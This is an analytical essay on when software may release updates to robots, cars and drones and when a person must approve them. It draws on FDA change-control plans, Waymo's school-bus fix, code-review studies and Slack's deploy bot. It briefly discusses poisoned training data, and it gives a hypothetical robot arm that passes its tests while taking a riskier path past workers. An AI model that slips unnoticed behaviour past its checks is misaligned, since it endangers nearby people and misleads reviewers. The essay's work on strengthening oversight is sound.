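Roads change after a car's model is frozen, but a company can keep collecting data and release a new frozen version every month. A harder problem is that the car's behaviour can change even if the model's weights stay fixed. The ITU expert warned that updates to map data could impair driver assistance and automated driving. A freeze strict enough to prevent this would leave cars driving with old maps.

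### The case for learning without a pause

Wang and colleagues argue that no fixed dataset can cover real use. Robots in homes and shops encounter new objects, new preferences and rare failures, and any single robot sees only a small part of this variety. *Learning from Fleet Experience* adds that if robots can learn only when trained people take over and correct them, learning cannot grow faster than the supply of those people. Approval has a similar limit. Someone who had to approve a new version every ten minutes would make 48 decisions in an eight-hour shift and would make few of them carefully.

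The variety of real use is a good reason to collect data from the whole fleet, but not a reason to skip review of new versions. Robots could upload their failures all day, and a person could approve one new version in the evening. The AgiBot experiments don't show how much that delay would reduce performance. Wang and colleagues' score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 with live learning, but the lower score came from a model that never used the new recordings, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the recordings from the benefit of using them within minutes.

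For robots that handle cartons, developers could fairly reply that if a supplier redesigns a carton overnight, the robots will drop it all day while a tested fix awaits human approval.

### What a delay costs

Delay is more serious when the update prevents injuries. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements to surgical devices from patients. A similar argument applies to cars, because people may be hurt while a good update waits for review.

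Review prevents more harm than it causes if

q · c · H > (1 − q) · b · D

Here q is the chance that an update is bad, c is the share of bad updates that reviewers stop, and H is the harm a bad update would do before the company withdrew it. The variable b is the harm that a good update prevents each day, and D is the number of days that review adds.

Suppose a good update prevents one injury crash every ten days, review takes five days, 1 update in 50 is bad, and reviewers stop half of the bad ones. If a bad update would cause ten injury crashes, review prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 crashes per update, but delaying good updates allows an average of 0.98 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.49. On these figures, review does more harm than good. If a bad update would cause 100 injury crashes, review prevents an average of 1.0 per update and is worth the delay. A company can use its crash records to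 estimate how many crashes a good update prevents per day, but it cannot know in advance how many a bad one would cause. That number is largest when a fault affects the whole fleet at once.

The argument also assumes that the update is beneficial, which the review is supposed to establish. In Li and colleagues' driving simulations, no update in the main experiment measurably beat the model it would have replaced. A company can cite its good record in response, but that record supports only a low value of q and doesn't show how bad the next bad update might be.

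Human approval may also account for less of the delay than people suppose. For Waymo's school-bus fix, detecting the fault sooner would have helped more than removing the safety committee. The fix took 56 days from the first known violation: 38 until the committee approved it, six more until installation began, and 12 for installation. Some of the 38 days may have gone on deliberation, but at least nine passed before Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October.

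### What a reviewer can examine

Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is safe, so a reviewer has to judge other evidence, starting with the training data. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich warns that companies often collect training data as a side effect of ordinary business, with little connection to where the system will work. A reviewer of an update to a delivery robot can ask how many recordings show rain, and refuse the update if none do.

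Reviewers are much less useful against poisoned data, which the carmakers' expert called a major issue in the UN debate. In the earlier example of 100 false recordings among a million, a reviewer who watches 1,000 at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one, and may not recognise it as false. It is more practical to check which machines supplied the recordings of rare, dangerous scenes.

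A reviewer can also look for what the tests leave out. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies study that Frueh describes, says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% performance, while engineers of safety-critical systems want about one error in a billion. A model that scores 97.5% will pass an automatic gate set at 97%, but a reviewer can examine what happened in the other 2.5% of cases, including whether any involved a child.

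Human reviewers perhaps add most by investigating unexplained changes. Suppose engineers retrain a robot arm to grip better, and it still passes every test but also finishes each task 8% faster. A reviewer investigates the speedup and finds that the arm now takes a shorter path past a bench where people work. Software could flag the change in speed, but a person still has to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

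Finally, a reviewer can limit the release, for example to cities where no snow is forecast, and an employer or a court can hold that person responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect how much people over-rely on automated advice. But if the reviewer has only an hour to decide and cannot delay the release, the review mainly provides someone to blame later.

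### Why reviewers miss things

The closest good evidence comes from people who check source code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment with 29 developers. Some reviewed programs unaided, some started from a review written by ChatGPT, and some started from an idealised automated review that was better than tools of the time could produce. Developers who started from an automated review looked mainly at the places it pointed to. ChatGPT's review did not help them find more serious faults than unaided developers, and even the idealised one saved no time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) notes that developers with automated help did find more minor issues.

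The experiment shows that a tool influences where people look, so they may pay little attention to faults it misses. It does not show that automated help makes people worse at finding serious faults. A developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) feared that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Developers at the company did not simply obey the bot, since they closed 26.2% of its comments without acting on them, but dismissing a false alarm is easier than noticing a fault the bot missed.

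The way a company presents test results can help reviewers avoid relying on them too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that people rely less on a machine's recommendation if they decide before seeing it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer could therefore study the failed test cases and write down a decision before seeing that the update has passed.

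Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which including a person increased the uptake of automated decision-making but reduced its accuracy. Human approval of updates could likewise reassure the public while making releases worse. Letting reviewers stop an update that passed the automatic tests, but not release one that failed, removes much of this danger. A poor reviewer could still delay good updates.

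### Change plans for medical devices

A company and its regulator can also agree in advance which updates may go ahead without another review. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a webinar by the US regulator of medical devices, explains how this works for devices that use AI. The plans are optional. A manufacturer submits one together with the device, in three parts:

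- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, and states whether they will happen automatically or manually, and on all devices or only some.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, the combined effect of all of them, and any effect on the rest of the device.

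The manufacturer can release a change without a new application if the plan includes the change and the manufacturer follows the agreed methods and meets the pass marks. It must still document what it did. If the change is not in the plan, or misses a pass mark, the manufacturer will probably need a new application. Rewriting the plan generally requires one too, so a company cannot simply widen its own limits. In their slides, Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) add that the protocol should cover how the company keeps test data separate and monitors devices after an update.

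The FDA's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining for speed, provided accuracy doesn't fall below an agreed level. If retraining makes the system 20% faster and its accuracy is statistically equivalent in tests, the manufacturer can release the retrained version. If the manufacturer wants the software to work with a different dose of the imaging drug, it needs a new application, because that change isn't in the plan and could affect safety.

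A plan cannot cover a change that takes the device outside its intended use. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a few specific changes that tests can verify. Devices that learn continuously can have a plan, but the agency suggests setting clear boundaries on automatic updates and talking to its staff early. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

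If each update is allowed to be half a percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates can lose five points without breaking the rule. The impact assessment prevents this by comparing each modified version with the unmodified device. An update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease, followed a plan of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original accuracy targets on patients whose data had not been used in training, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

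A plan removes the regulator's repeat review. The company's own staff can still examine every version, and only a plan for automatic changes would remove that check too. The system in the cancer example also highlights lesions for further evaluation, so its output is not the final decision, whereas a robot arm acts on its output at once.

Critics object that companies cannot foresee their most useful changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says this of innovative devices, and adds that the cost of new assessments often leads manufacturers to sell models that never change, even though these become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. The reply is that an unforeseen change is the kind that most needs a person's attention. But the loss of accuracy is a real problem, and regulators who want companies to keep improving their models need to make the full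 review reasonably quick.

A plan can also be too vague to limit anything, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed a plan must be.

### Three updates

A similar plan could divide updates to robots, cars and drones into those that software may release alone and those that need human review. Letting software release an update alone is reasonable when tests can measure the likely failures before release and something outside the update limits the harm if the tests are wrong. The limits in the table are hypothetical.

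| Update | Software alone may release it if | A person must approve it if |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot's grip | The robot drops no more cartons in 2,000 test picks, and separate controls still limit its load, speed and working area | The robot will carry new kinds of load, use a new tool or work in a new place |
| Car's response to school buses | It only adds a temporary restriction, such as avoiding streets near schools | It changes how the car behaves near a stopped school bus, even as a side effect |
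| Drone's obstacle avoidance | Only the obstacle detector changes, it misses no more obstacles of any kind than the original, and the drone flies over nearly empty land | The drone flies over people, or the update changes how it plans a path or avoids aircraft |

Human review is easiest to drop for updates to the grip. Twenty robots can make 2,000 test picks in about 17 minutes, at ten seconds per pick. If the drop rate rose from 2% to 3.5%, the test would record about 70 drops instead of 40, which is easy to detect. The main danger is that a better grip lets the arm lift two cartons, which lengthens its braking distance. A separate load sensor prevents this by stopping the arm when the load exceeds the weight of one carton, and the retrained policy cannot switch the sensor off. With the sensor in place, having a person approve every version would add little.

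For school buses, the harm could be a child's death, and the tests could take nearly half a school year. The regression of September 2025 also shows how a carelessly written plan would fail. It came from a new prediction method, so a plan that sorted updates by purpose would have tested only the accuracy of the predictions. The plan has to name behaviour that must not change, such as staying stopped while the stop arm is out, and require a person to review any update that changes this behaviour in staged tests. The FDA's requirement to assess the whole device supports this approach.

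Human approval of Waymo's fix did not prevent later violations, which is a good reason to demand better evidence from the reviewers, such as joint tests of prediction and priority rules. Carmakers could also cite it as a reason to remove the reviewers, but that argument is weak because no quick automatic test could take their place. The company can keep its cars away from schools while it waits for review, so the delay does not have to leave children exposed.

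The drone falls in between. Suppose engineers retrain its detector on thin wires. They can use recorded flights to check within hours whether it finds more wires and whether it has become worse at finding branches or cranes, but not to learn how the drone will fly when it detects wires that aren't there. It might swerve, or hover until its battery runs low. The danger depends on how many people are below. A crash is 800 times less likely to hit someone over farmland with five people outdoors per square kilometre than over a city district with 4,000. A company could let software release the update for use over farmland, then have a person examine a month of flights before any drone uses it over a town. A person should still review any change to how the drone avoids aircraft before it is released, even for farmland, because helicopters also fly low over empty fields.

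### Replacing a reviewer gradually

Slack, the workplace messaging company, shows how an organisation can test an automatic gate before trusting it. Its ReleaseBot watches for anomalies while new software goes out. Slack's *The Scary Thing About Automating Deploys* argues that computers are faster and more vigilant than people, but admits that a single bug in an automated system could very quickly bring down the whole service. DX's *How Slack automates deploys* reports that for three months the bot worked alongside the staff who supervised releases, and its warnings always came before theirs.

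A carmaker would learn much less from three months of this. If it releases a version every month and 1 in 50 is bad, it will see about one bad version every four years. It could instead add deliberately faulty versions to the approval queue and block them from reaching any car. If reviewers caught 12 out of 20, their true success rate would probably lie between 36% and 81%. If software caught 19 of the same 20, the company would have a fair case for letting software handle faults of that kind. But engineers can plant only the faults they have thought of, so a high score for people or software is weak evidence that they would catch a fault as unexpected as the school-bus regression.
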